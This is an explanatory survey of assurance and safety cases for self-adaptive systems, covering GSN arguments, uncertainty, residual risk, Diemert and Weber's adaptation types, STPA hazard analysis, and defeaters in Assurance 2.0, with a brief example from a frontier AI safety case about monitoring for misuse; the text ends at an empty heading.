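# Assurance cases for self-adaptive systems: arguing about goals, uncertainty and residual risk

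## Self-adaptive systems, assurance cases and residual risk

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration while it runs, with little or no human help. Examples include adaptive thermostats, delivery robots, underwater survey vehicles and currency-trading software. If a failure could injure someone or lose a lot of money, the people responsible for the system usually have to explain why anyone should trust it. They do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system will behave as required in a stated environment. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

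Assurance cases fit self-adaptive systems badly because engineers have traditionally finished the safety case before the system goes into use, whereas a self-adaptive system keeps changing afterwards. An argument that was sound at release can therefore stop being sound without anyone changing it. Even a good argument leaves some risk of harm, which somebody has to estimate and then accept or refuse.

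### The managed system and the managing system

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. To stay out of traffic, it has to work out where the pavement ends. Pavements differ from city to city, they wear out, and workers repair them with new materials. A city might paint some kerbs bright red to stop cars from parking there, and a robot with one fixed configuration might then fail to find the edge. If the robot instead holds several configurations, tuned to different surfaces and weather, and switches between them as conditions change, it is self-adaptive. (Autonomy alone isn't enough. A robot that finds its own way with a single unchanging configuration is autonomous but not self-adaptive.)

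Such a system has two parts. The managed system does the job, here steering along the pavement and delivering the parcel. The managing system monitors the managed system and the street, and reconfigures the managed system when necessary. Most designs of the managing system follow a loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) traces the idea to IBM's work on "autonomic computing" around the turn of the century, which was modelled on the human autonomic nervous system.

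Suppose the robot's operators want two deliveries per hour, but the robot keeps stopping because of the red kerbs and makes only one. The monitoring step records the delivery rate and the camera data, and updates a model of the current situation in the shared knowledge. The analysis step compares the model with the target, finds a shortfall and generates adaptation options, which are configurations the managing system could switch the managed system to. One option might be a detector setting tuned for painted edges. The planning step selects the best option and works out how to switch to it safely, for instance by halting the robot first. The execution step carries out the plan, and the loop starts again.

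Diemert and Weber look for hazards in the managed system because only it physically interacts with the street. But the managing system can still cause an accident by selecting a bad configuration, and the robot could also have an accident while switching configurations. Diemert and Weber therefore call an adaptation safe only if every configuration it can lead to and every action along the way is safe. The burden on the safety argument varies with the type of adaptation, since some adaptations (adjusting the voice control to a local accent, say) hardly affect safety and others affect it a great deal.

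### Assurance cases and the Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their assurance arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules, and GSN users maintain the standard through the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England.

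A small argument about the software of a heating system shows how the notation works. It comes from Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. At the top, in a rectangle, is a claim: the system is safe at all times. GSN's own word for a claim is "goal". Nobody could check so broad a claim directly, so the argument divides it. A parallelogram underneath holds the strategy, a short description of the reasoning step, which in this case is to treat the system's two functions, control and monitoring, separately. Three narrower claims follow:

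- the control function is safe, with simulation results as evidence;
- the monitoring function is safe, with test results as evidence;
- the two functions are independent of each other, with a formal proof as evidence.

GSN represents each item of evidence as a circle, called a "solution", which contains only a reference to the evidence, not a claim.

The argument would fail without the claim of independence, which is easy to overlook. Even if each function is safe on its own, the two together might not be, because a fault in one could corrupt data that the other relies on.

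Three further elements supply background. Context states the conditions under which a claim holds, such as the type of building. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as the standard's example that all credible hazards have been identified. A justification gives the reason for choosing a claim or strategy. Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by", and lines with hollow arrowheads mean "in the context of". The lines may branch and rejoin but never form a loop, because a claim that supported itself would prove nothing. A hollow diamond under a claim marks a part of the argument the author has not yet developed. This is useful for self-adaptive systems, where some evidence can only be produced after deployment. Calinescu and colleagues, for example, have software complete a partial case at run time.

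Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, as the standard itself warns. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that the notation also leaves experts to judge whether a claim needs all of its supporting claims or just one, how much of the argument a piece of context applies to, and what to do when items of evidence conflict or depend on each other.

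### Two trees that look alike

Engineers of self-adaptive systems draw another kind of tree, the goal model, which breaks down what a system must achieve into subgoals and finally into tasks that a person or a machine can carry out. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a smart home whose top goal is the comfort of its residents. The next level down is a constant warm temperature, and the level below that defines "warm" for the living room and the kitchen. The tasks at the bottom are to open or close a window by hand, or to run a heater automatically.

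This goal model has a similar shape to the heating argument, with something broad at the top and something concrete at the bottom, partly because goal-based requirements methods such as KAOS influenced early GSN. A goal model sets out what the system must achieve, while an assurance argument gives people reasons to believe that it does. "Keep the living room warm" is an objective the system can meet or miss, whereas "the control function is safe" is a proposition someone can dispute. Engineers break down an objective by asking how to achieve it until they reach tasks, and they break down a claim by asking why anyone should believe it until they reach evidence. An engineer could therefore complete a goal model without any evidence that the heater works.

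"Goal" means an objective in a goal model and a proposition in GSN, so it is clearer to call the objective a "system goal" and the proposition a "claim". The system goals determine what many of the claims have to be about. If the residents decide that 19 degrees is warm enough, the goal model changes, and a claim about keeping the room at 21 no longer addresses a system goal.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

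The designers of the smart home cannot know in advance how many rooms it will have, what temperatures the residents will like or how cold the winters will be. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list 15 sources of uncertainty of this sort, in four classes:

- The system itself. Engineers reason about a model of the system, and any model leaves things out. The model also goes out of date as the system adapts. Components that learn from data can end up behaving in ways that are hard to predict.
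- Its goals. Stakeholders struggle to say exactly what they want, and later they change their minds, or a new regulation changes the requirements for them.
- Its environment. Sensors are noisy, and the available ones may not be enough to tell which situation the system is in.
- People. Users and operators don't always behave as the designers expected. Outside suppliers may change a component without telling the owner of the system that depends on it.

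Uncertainty can also be classed as aleatory or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the thing itself, as when two readings from the same sensor differ slightly although the temperature has not changed. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when nobody has yet measured how the robot's detector performs on red kerbs. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only show how large chance variation is, not remove it. In practice the two are hard to separate. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues class five of their 15 sources of uncertainty as purely epistemic, the other ten as possibly either, and none as purely aleatory. Machine learning is one of the ten. From the application's side the problem is limited data, while to a user the statistical learning process looks like a source of randomness.

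This four-class scheme is more a convenience than a settled theory, and Mahdavi Hezavehi's overview uses six classes of sources instead. The smart-home example comes from a 2023 seminar of 30 researchers in Bertinoro, Italy. In their report on the seminar, Weyns and colleagues say that the field still lacks a comprehensive understanding of uncertainty. They say most research has dealt with unknown values inside a model, such as a component's failure rate, and much less with the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. That possibility seems more worrying for a safety argument.

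### Residual risk and confidence

The standard vocabulary of risk comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and the guide accepts that every product has some. Safety, on this definition, means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is a good deal less than freedom from risk. (As Diemert and Weber remark, the safest delivery robot is the one that never leaves the garage.)

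Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the electrical standards body IEC, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added theirs. This distinction is less clear in a self-adaptive system, because the managing system keeps choosing configurations after the designer's work is finished. According to Mahdavi Hezavehi, existing systems rarely weigh risk when making these choices; most compare the expected benefits of the options, and some also consider the overhead of switching.

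Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. One in 10,000 is a limit on how often the system fails, and it becomes a risk when someone also specifies how bad a failure would be. The 90% describes the evidence, so more testing could raise the assessor's confidence in the same limit to 99% without any change to the system.

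*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes two common ways to understand the 90%. On the classical reading, a system that failed more often than once in 10,000 uses would have had at most a 10% chance of passing all its tests. This requires about 23,000 tests without a failure, if the tests are independent. On the Bayesian reading, the assessor starts with a probability distribution over the failure rate, updates it on the test results and ends up 90% sure that the rate is below the limit.

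Neither number alone gives the chance that the system will fail the next time someone uses it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out how bad that chance could be. Let *y* be the limit on the failure rate and *x* the assessor's doubt, here 0.0001 and 0.1. In the worst case, the failure rate sits exactly at the limit if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next use is then

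(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy* = 0.10009,

or about one in ten. The doubt swamps the claim. This is deliberately pessimistic, since an assessor who isn't sure about one in 10,000 seldom thinks that the system fails every time. If the assessor could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the same arithmetic would give about one in 900. Bloomfield and colleagues mention limits of that kind but consider them harder to defend.

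A designer lowers the failure rate by changing the system, whereas analysis and testing often raise confidence without changing it. British safety regulation has long required risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and Bloomfield and colleagues argue for a companion principle, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, similarly separate confidence in a limit on the failure rate from the probability that software will get through a given number of future uses without failing. The cautious starting beliefs differ between the two calculations. The distinction now also appears in work on safety cases for advanced AI models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable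 cyber risk, and confidence is the degree of belief in that claim.

### Guarantees when the uncertainty never ends

Those 23,000 tests covered one configuration in one set of conditions. When the managing system switches to another configuration, or the city repaints its kerbs, it is unclear how much of the evidence still applies. The central difficulty is how to guarantee that a system will meet its goals throughout its life when new uncertainty keeps arising.

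One response is to narrow the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The delivery robot could go out only in fair weather, on a few downtown streets with uniform pavements. That helps, but it makes the robot less useful, and even those streets change. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues propose "perpetual assurances", in which people and the system keep producing evidence and fitting it into the argument from the first design to the end of use. They acknowledge that this is demanding. The updated argument has to be ready before the system does anything that the old one didn't cover, and people must still be able to audit it. The tools that produce the new evidence also need assurance, so part of the problem recurs with them.

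Researchers have approached this difficulty with different kinds of evidence. Conceptual analysis can establish what a safety argument must show for each type of adaptation and how reviewers should handle doubts, but it cannot show that a particular robot is safe. Mathematical methods can turn mixed evidence into a confidence figure, or a goal model into a formula for reliability and cost, but the results depend on the accuracy of the inputs. Model checking calculates automatically and exhaustively whether, or how probably, a mathematical model has some property. It can run while the system operates, but it covers nothing that the model leaves out. Engineers can use simulators and test vehicles to test learned components under conditions they choose. Operating records come from real streets, but serious accidents are rare, so it takes a long time to collect enough records to learn much about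 them. Laws and standards define developers' obligations to regulators and the public, and studies of engineers and their software tools show how people build and check these cases in practice.

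## What a safety argument must show for each type of self-adaptation

How much a safety case must show depends on what the managing system can change. In the 2022 paper that introduced the delivery robot, Diemert and Weber sorted adaptations into four types on this basis and set out what the safety case must argue for each. Their 2023 paper, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, restates the scheme and relaxes one of its rules.

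They call a self-adaptive system safety-critical if a wrong, unintended or badly timed action by its managed system could contribute to a hazard or fail to limit a hazard's effects. They define a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident in worst-case environmental conditions. An adaptation option is safe if applying it neither causes nor contributes to a hazardous state in the managed system.

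That definition treats each option as either safe or unsafe, without probabilities. The evidence for safety is never conclusive, so an option judged safe still carries some residual risk. The four types also assume that the managing system works as its designers intended, so its own faults need a separate analysis.

### One water heater, four arguments

Diemert and Weber use a water heater as their running example. Its only hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. A controller adjusts the heating to hold the water at a target temperature, and the managing system changes the controller.

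In a Type 0 adaptation, the managing system doesn't affect any safety-critical function. Suppose the heater has an independent cut-off that stops the heating before the hazard can occur. The managing system can then install any controller at all. A bad one might leave the water lukewarm, but the cut-off prevents scalding. The safety case has to argue that the cut-off works and that nothing the managing system does can impair it. The second claim needs more care than it seems to. Diemert and Weber give the example of a monitoring probe that makes so many network requests that a critical task runs short of processor time. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* describes adaptations that reconfigure the safeguards themselves, and those can't count as Type 0. Most of the residual risk is that the cut-off fails. If its temperature sensor sticks, for example, the user's only protection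 is a controller that nobody has checked for safety.

Without the cut-off, the controller becomes safety-critical. In a Type I adaptation, the managing system chooses from a fixed set of options, each of which engineers have shown before deployment to be safe in any conditions the system might encounter. The heater might have ten such controllers. Its engineers can finish the safety case before the heater ships, because it consists of an ordinary safety case for each controller and a claim that the managing system installs only those ten. They also need to argue that switching between controllers is safe, and ten controllers allow 90 different switches.

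The weak point of Type I is the phrase "any conditions", which in practice means any conditions the engineers thought of. If they assumed that the inflow never exceeds 25 °C and the owner later connects a solar preheater, the evidence no longer holds for any of the ten controllers. Koopman (2025), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly criticises the British defence standard for defining a safety case in terms of "a given operating environment", even though real environments change and nobody ever defines them completely.

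A Type II adaptation also chooses from a fixed set of options, but each option is safe only within added limits on the operational domain or the state of the system. For example, one of the heater's controllers might be valid only while the inflow is cold and fast enough to carry the heat away, because the same setting could overheat a trickle. Engineers therefore complete one part of the argument at design time by showing that each controller is safe within its limits. The managing system must complete the other part just before each switch by showing that the limits currently hold, and it records the evidence for this in a dynamic assurance case.

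Residual risk arises when a controller runs outside its limits, as when somebody half closes a tap and the flow through the heater drops. A convincing safety case would also have to show how quickly the managing system detects this and whether it has a safe option to switch to. The deadline comes from the definition of the hazard, which allows the outflow to stay above 90 °C for no more than 2 seconds.

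In 2022, Diemert and Weber required the limits to tighten with each successive Type II adaptation, so a heater that had switched to the controller for cold, fast inflow could never return to one with wider limits. In 2023 they relaxed this rule, keeping it only for a special case, Type IIb, and otherwise letting the system return to an earlier configuration if the conditions for it hold. This makes the heater more useful, but its safety now depends on a correct reading before every switch, including the switches back.

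In a Type III adaptation, nobody can list the options or show that they are safe in advance. For example, the heater's controller might be a neural network that the managing system alters during use, simulating each new version before it takes over. These versions don't exist when the safety case is written, so the case has to show that the check is adequate. This means showing that the simulation represents the heater well enough, covers enough situations and finishes in time, and that the heater falls back to a safe configuration when no version passes.

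No automatic check is perfect, and small error rates add up when changes are frequent. Suppose one proposed network in 100 is unsafe and the simulation misses one unsafe network in 100. One proposal in 10,000 then results in an unsafe controller, or about one every 14 months at one proposal an hour. The misses would probably cluster, since a simulator that models slow inflow wrongly will tend to pass every network that handles slow inflow badly. Each accepted change also produces a new version of the assurance case, and *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) examines how much confidence the claims in any one version deserve.

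### Positive trust balance

When a system with Type III adaptation is deployed, nobody yet knows how well the check will work in use. Diemert and Weber rely on positive trust balance to deal with this problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020) proposed it for a similar problem with cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*.

A common target for self-driving cars, known as a positive risk balance, is a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. Confirming this by road testing would probably take billions of miles, more than any developer can drive before release. Koopman and Wagner call this a cyclic dependency because only deployment can produce the data a developer needs to justify deployment with high confidence.

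They illustrate the difficulty with a developer who simulates 10 billion miles of driving, builds the simulations from 100 million miles of recorded road data, and validates them with 10 million miles of road tests. If a kind of event happens at random, on average once in 100 million miles, the chance that it is missing from the recorded data is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, and the chance that it is missing from the road tests is *e*⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. One kind of event this rare hardly matters, but if there are 200, the fleet meets one of them every 500,000 miles on average, and the developer has no recording of about 74 of the kinds.

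Koopman and Wagner propose deploying a system when its *expected* level of safety is acceptable, even though the uncertainty around that estimate is still uncomfortably large. In return, they hold the developer to stricter obligations: as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture, and feedback from operation that covers near misses as well as crashes. The feedback comes through safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to claims in the safety case.

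Monitoring after deployment cannot make the first trip safer, but it can reduce harm over the system's life by shortening the time a wrong estimate goes uncorrected. Koopman and Wagner are cautious about whether this justifies deployment. They write that the net risk "might" be tolerable if developers can rely on feedback to reduce the uncertainty aggressively, and they reject low initial standards excused by a promise to fix bugs later.

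The argument works only if two conditions hold. First, the expected risk must be acceptable even when it includes the chance that the developer is badly wrong. This is hard to meet because, as Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright calculated, the risk from that doubt can far exceed the claimed risk in the worst case. Second, near misses must be much more common than accidents, so that engineers can learn from them before many people are hurt. That seems plausible for cars that brake too late, but less so for a heater, which might scald someone without warning.

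Koopman and Wagner don't say how wide the error bars may be, or what finding should require withdrawing the fleet. So positive trust balance explains well what a developer owes the public after release, but the case for releasing the system still rests on evidence collected beforehand. Later work supplies some of the missing numbers. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have formalised "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a calculated lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a set period ahead. Exposure starts small and grows as safe operation raises the bound.

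Type III adaptation makes the operating record weaker evidence about the current system. If the heater changes its network every hour, nearly all of its record comes from networks it no longer uses. The record can support a claim about the simulation check, which stays the same, but it supports a claim about the current network only indirectly. Cars with occasional software updates have the same problem to a lesser degree. Even a proven positive risk balance wouldn't be enough to show that a system is acceptable. Koopman and Widen treat it as one of several criteria for autonomous vehicles, alongside not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently.

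### Finding the ways an adaptation can go wrong

All four arguments presuppose that somebody has worked out how the hazard could come about. Diemert and Weber do this with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson. Older methods mostly look for broken components, such as a stuck valve. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as specified. The analyst

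1. identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them;
2. draws the system as a set of controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them;
3. asks of each command whether it could cause a hazard if the controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time;
4. describes scenarios in which each of these "unsafe control actions" could occur.

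Diemert and Weber also apply this to the managing system. They found that most earlier hazard analyses for self-adaptive systems covered only the managed system and assumed that the managing system carries out adaptations faithfully. They treat the monitor, analyser, planner and executor of the MAPE-K loop as controllers, and the shared knowledge as their common model of the world, which may be wrong. They add a step in which the analyst classifies the adaptation, because the type determines what to look for. For Type I, the managing system might apply an option from outside the approved set, perhaps because the stored set is corrupt. For Type II, the analyst also considers late or inaccurate monitoring, and for Type III, a late fallback or conflicting goals.

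One unsafe control action they identified for the heater, which they analysed as Type II, is the monitor recording a change in the inflow late. Suppose the water is running cold and fast when someone half closes the tap. The monitor hasn't yet recorded the change, so the analyser reads the old value and wrongly determines that the limits for the hard-heating controller still hold. The planner selects that controller, the executor installs it, and slow water passes a heater set for fast water and comes out above 90 °C. No component has broken, and the dynamic assurance case contains fresh evidence for the false claim that the limits hold. One sensible remedy would be to forbid any switch that relies on a reading older than some fixed age.

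Diemert and Weber also analysed two systems published by other researchers: DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network that reports to security staff, and UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

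The underwater vehicle shows how a Type III check can fail. The vehicle generates its own configurations and verifies them by model checking as it travels. In one scenario, a sensor slows down and the probe reports this correctly, but the vehicle's stored model of how accuracy falls with speed is wrong. The analyser uses that model to choose a higher speed, at which the sensors record bad data. A check that relied on the same model could not catch the mistake.

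The counts show that the method can be applied and that it turns up credible problems, but not that it finds all of them or more than ordinary STPA would. Diemert and Weber did the analyses themselves and wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action, out of a very large number of combinations. They did not test whether other analysts would get similar results, and they acknowledge that the method may not suit managing systems with a different design from MAPE-K. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points out another obstacle, which is that STPA takes a lot of labour and needs experts. Learned controllers add a further difficulty because the steps of STPA no longer map neatly onto engineered components. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

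Diemert and Weber's analysis also stops when the system goes into use. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a toolchain that instead runs a safety and security analysis inside the MAPE-K loop of a quadcopter and passes risk values for each hazard to the planner. The planner can then take current risk into account, but the safety case must also justify the tool that calculates the risk.

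### Changes that people make

People also change these systems when they retrain detectors, patch security holes or respond to new laws. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, covering autonomous systems with learned components. The templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which is related to GSN. One template deals with change over time. Near the top, its argument splits into two claims, that the system meets its safety requirements at deployment and that it will continue to meet them in future.

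The claim about the future rests on three narrower claims. The first is that the changes the stakeholders agree on are adequate, which calls for an assessment of how each change affects the requirements and hazards. The second is that the engineers implement and deploy the changes correctly, which calls for retesting and perhaps a phased release. During a phased release, vehicles with different software versions share the road, so the argument has to cover how they interact. The third is that the organisation has an adequate infrastructure for change, one that can handle an immediate component failure, a security update some months later and new legislation over a longer period. That infrastructure will itself need to change, which could lead to an endless regress that Bloomfield and colleagues simply cut off after one level.

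The template lists reasons to doubt each part of the argument and possible remedies, some more convincing than others. If engineers can't trace a change in a learned component to a particular requirement, the suggested remedy is more testing. The worked example for changes to learned components leaves open whether retesting is sufficient. The template also requires people to weigh the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system alone, since an old version with a known flaw may be more dangerous than a less familiar new one.

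The template fits Type III adaptation least well, because no stakeholder agrees to each hourly change to a neural network. For changes too frequent for the process to capture, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring and advance agreement on the range within which parameters may vary. If engineers could show that every setting in that range is safe, the adaptation would become closer to Type I or II, and the safety argument would be much easier. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a large neural network.

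### From a list of claims to evidence

The types, the hazard analysis and the templates all help an engineer work out which claims a safety case needs. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) outlined an assurance case for an experimental autonomous vehicle. They worked down from the claims they wanted to make and up from the evidence they could realistically get, and looked for gaps between the two.

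One gap concerned image recognition, where the case needs a claim that small disturbances in an image won't make the vehicle misclassify it. Researchers can sometimes prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small neighbourhood of a given image. These proofs are sound, but they don't establish the claim, because the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary and nobody can list in advance all the images the vehicle will encounter.

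The outline also called for evidence about the ordinary code around the learned components, which is easy to overlook when attention is on the neural network. Work on the argument alone could not have shown whether that code was sound. Bloomfield and colleagues ran an automatic code analysis on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks, which could allow the program to load wrong but plausible weights into the network.

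## How doubts about an argument are found, answered or accepted

The memory leaks and missing checks in YOLO are reasons to doubt any safety argument that relies on the program. Assurance engineers call such a reason a defeater, a term they borrowed from the philosopher John Pollock. A defeater can target a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Engineers write defeaters down partly to counter confirmation bias, because people building a safety case want it to succeed and so tend to notice what supports it.

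Suppose engineers claim that the water heater never delivers water above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, and cite test results as evidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the outflow stayed at 93 °C for 5 seconds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim. If the engineers ran every test with cold inflow, the heater may still be safe with warm inflow, but the tests don't show it. Some authors add a third kind, undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself, such as a badly calibrated thermometer. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses only the first two terms and counts weak evidence as undercutting.

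### What a doubt does to the claims above it

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for working out how much of an argument a defeater affects. The paper classes each claim as true, false or unsupported.

| State of the defeater | Effect on the claim it challenges | What people do next |
|---|---|---|
| Left open | Unsupported | Investigate the defeater |
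| Sustained | Unsupported | Change the argument, and perhaps the system |
| Refuted | None | Keep the defeater on file as a comment |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | None | Justify in writing why the risk is tolerable |

If a claim is unsupported, so is every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument. One open question about a thermometer therefore leaves the whole case incomplete. A sustained defeater usually makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because it may only cast doubt on the claim. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which states the precise opposite of the claim. Similarly, a false subclaim doesn't make the claim above it false. If the heater's cut-off doesn't work, the controller may still keep the water below the limit.

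Accepting a defeater has the same logical effect as refuting it, so a finished case can show its top claim as true while a known flaw remains in the system. The only safeguards are the written justification for accepting the defeater and the people who check it.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a new light. The argument that the light is OK rests on the claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK and that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that any of the three parts might work now and fail soon, an objection that also applies to every self-adaptive system. The electrician can show that the bulb is long-life, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the defeater stays open and the top claim is unsupported. The remedy is to revise the claim to cover a stated period of future use and argue for that.

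When a sustained defeater reveals a flaw in the system itself, one possible repair is to add a runtime monitor that detects and masks the dangerous condition. In a self-adaptive system, the managing system can often act as this monitor. The assurance case then needs claims about the monitor, and those claims have their own defeaters.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

These rules are part of Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020 because they had seen existing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems with learned components. It sets a stricter standard of reasoning than most assurance cases meet. A step is deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

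Making a step deductive usually takes an extra claim, called a side claim. If an argument goes through the heater's hazards one by one, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument also covers combinations of them. Stating this assumption, which a reader could otherwise easily overlook, gives a reviewer a definite claim to challenge.

The method also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers trust a test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed, because they validated it thoroughly on the previous version of the system. But the requirements have since changed slightly, and the validation would have succeeded even if the oracle misjudges the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worthless unless the engineers know more about how the oracle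 works. This standard is hard to meet for self-adaptive systems, where much of the evidence comes from earlier configurations.

Assurance 2.0 treats the search for defeaters as a separate activity, comparable to hazard analysis. One technique is to have a second team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The second team has the easier job, since a single strong defeater is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, suggests widening the search in stages, from the team that wrote the case to colleagues who had no part in it and then to outsiders. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. According to someone involved, the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

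The search for doubts ends when the case meets the indefeasibility criterion, which means that everyone has dealt with the known doubts and is confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* presents this as a test of justification rather than of knowledge, because knowing that the claim is true would take omniscience. It also offers a more realistic version, in which nobody can *imagine* new information that would change the conclusion. The criterion then depends on the imagination of the people applying it, so a team that has never seen a red kerb could meet it in good faith and still be wrong about the delivery robot.

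### Doubts that somebody has to accept

Some doubts survive the search. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, list residual risk as one of four perspectives on a case, alongside logical soundness, probability and the debate over defeaters. (They put a probability on an argument only after judging it sound, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) gives their newest method for doing so.)

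In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they derive three kinds of residual doubt by asking how a claim could be false when the argument for it looks complete. The probability that the claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of these doubts:

- A deductiveness doubt is a suspicion that the subclaims leave something out. Engineers may design a system to survive any two faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible.
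- An evidential doubt is usually a small weakness that affects a whole type of evidence. Automatic code analysis, for instance, raises alarms that people have to review, and people sometimes dismiss a real one.
- An interior doubt concerns a reasoning step that is logically in order but may not apply to this system. If the written justification is merely unconvincing, an assessor might accept the doubt. If the step could be wrong, someone has to investigate and settle it.

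Barrett and colleagues restate these three and tentatively add a fourth, contextual doubt, which concerns outside conditions the developer can't control. It overlaps with the first kind, since a third fault may well come from the environment, but the label is useful for self-adaptive systems because it draws attention to the limits of the operational domain.

Bloomfield and Rushby also grade residual doubts by the risk they pose. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold of concern by itself, so it cannot be accepted. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it, so they have to be counted. Ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. In a car's vision system, for example, each reason for misreading a scene may be very rare, yet together they may cause frequent failures. These errors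 may still be harmless if they affect only isolated video frames, with correct frames before and after.

At the end, an assessor writes a "sentencing statement", which records the decision on whether the system is safe enough to deploy and the reasons for it. The proposed headings include the doubts the assessor explored and the evidence that would have disproved the case. The statement also identifies who made the decision. But Bloomfield and Rushby leave experts to set the threshold and judge the size of each risk as best they can, which is a large gap in an otherwise strict method.

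### A doubt about monitoring in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues ran into this gap when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for an advanced AI model. The harm in question is that criminals might use the model for cyberattacks, including attacks of a kind nobody has seen before. Part of the argument is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

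1. monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
2. the developer then revises the safety case promptly;
3. the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

A side claim is that there are no delays between these activities. The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues don't present the argument as strong.

An obvious defeater for the first subclaim is that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues think this defeater would quite likely be sustained. To see how acceptance would work, they assume that monitoring eventually finds every attack and that the only remaining doubt is whether it does so within a day.

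Someone then has to assess the risk of that delay, meaning how likely a late detection is and how much damage it would allow. Nobody can do this convincingly, because the attacks are new by definition. The safety case relied on monitoring because nobody could evaluate such attacks in advance, but assessing the doubt about monitoring requires that same evaluation. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, but they don't develop an argument based on it.

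A residual doubt has to be minor, but the example also assumes, without argument, that this one is. Showing this is the hardest step, and a self-adaptive robot that relies on a monitor to recognise unfamiliar streets would face the same difficulty.

### Where uncertainty enters an argument about machine learning

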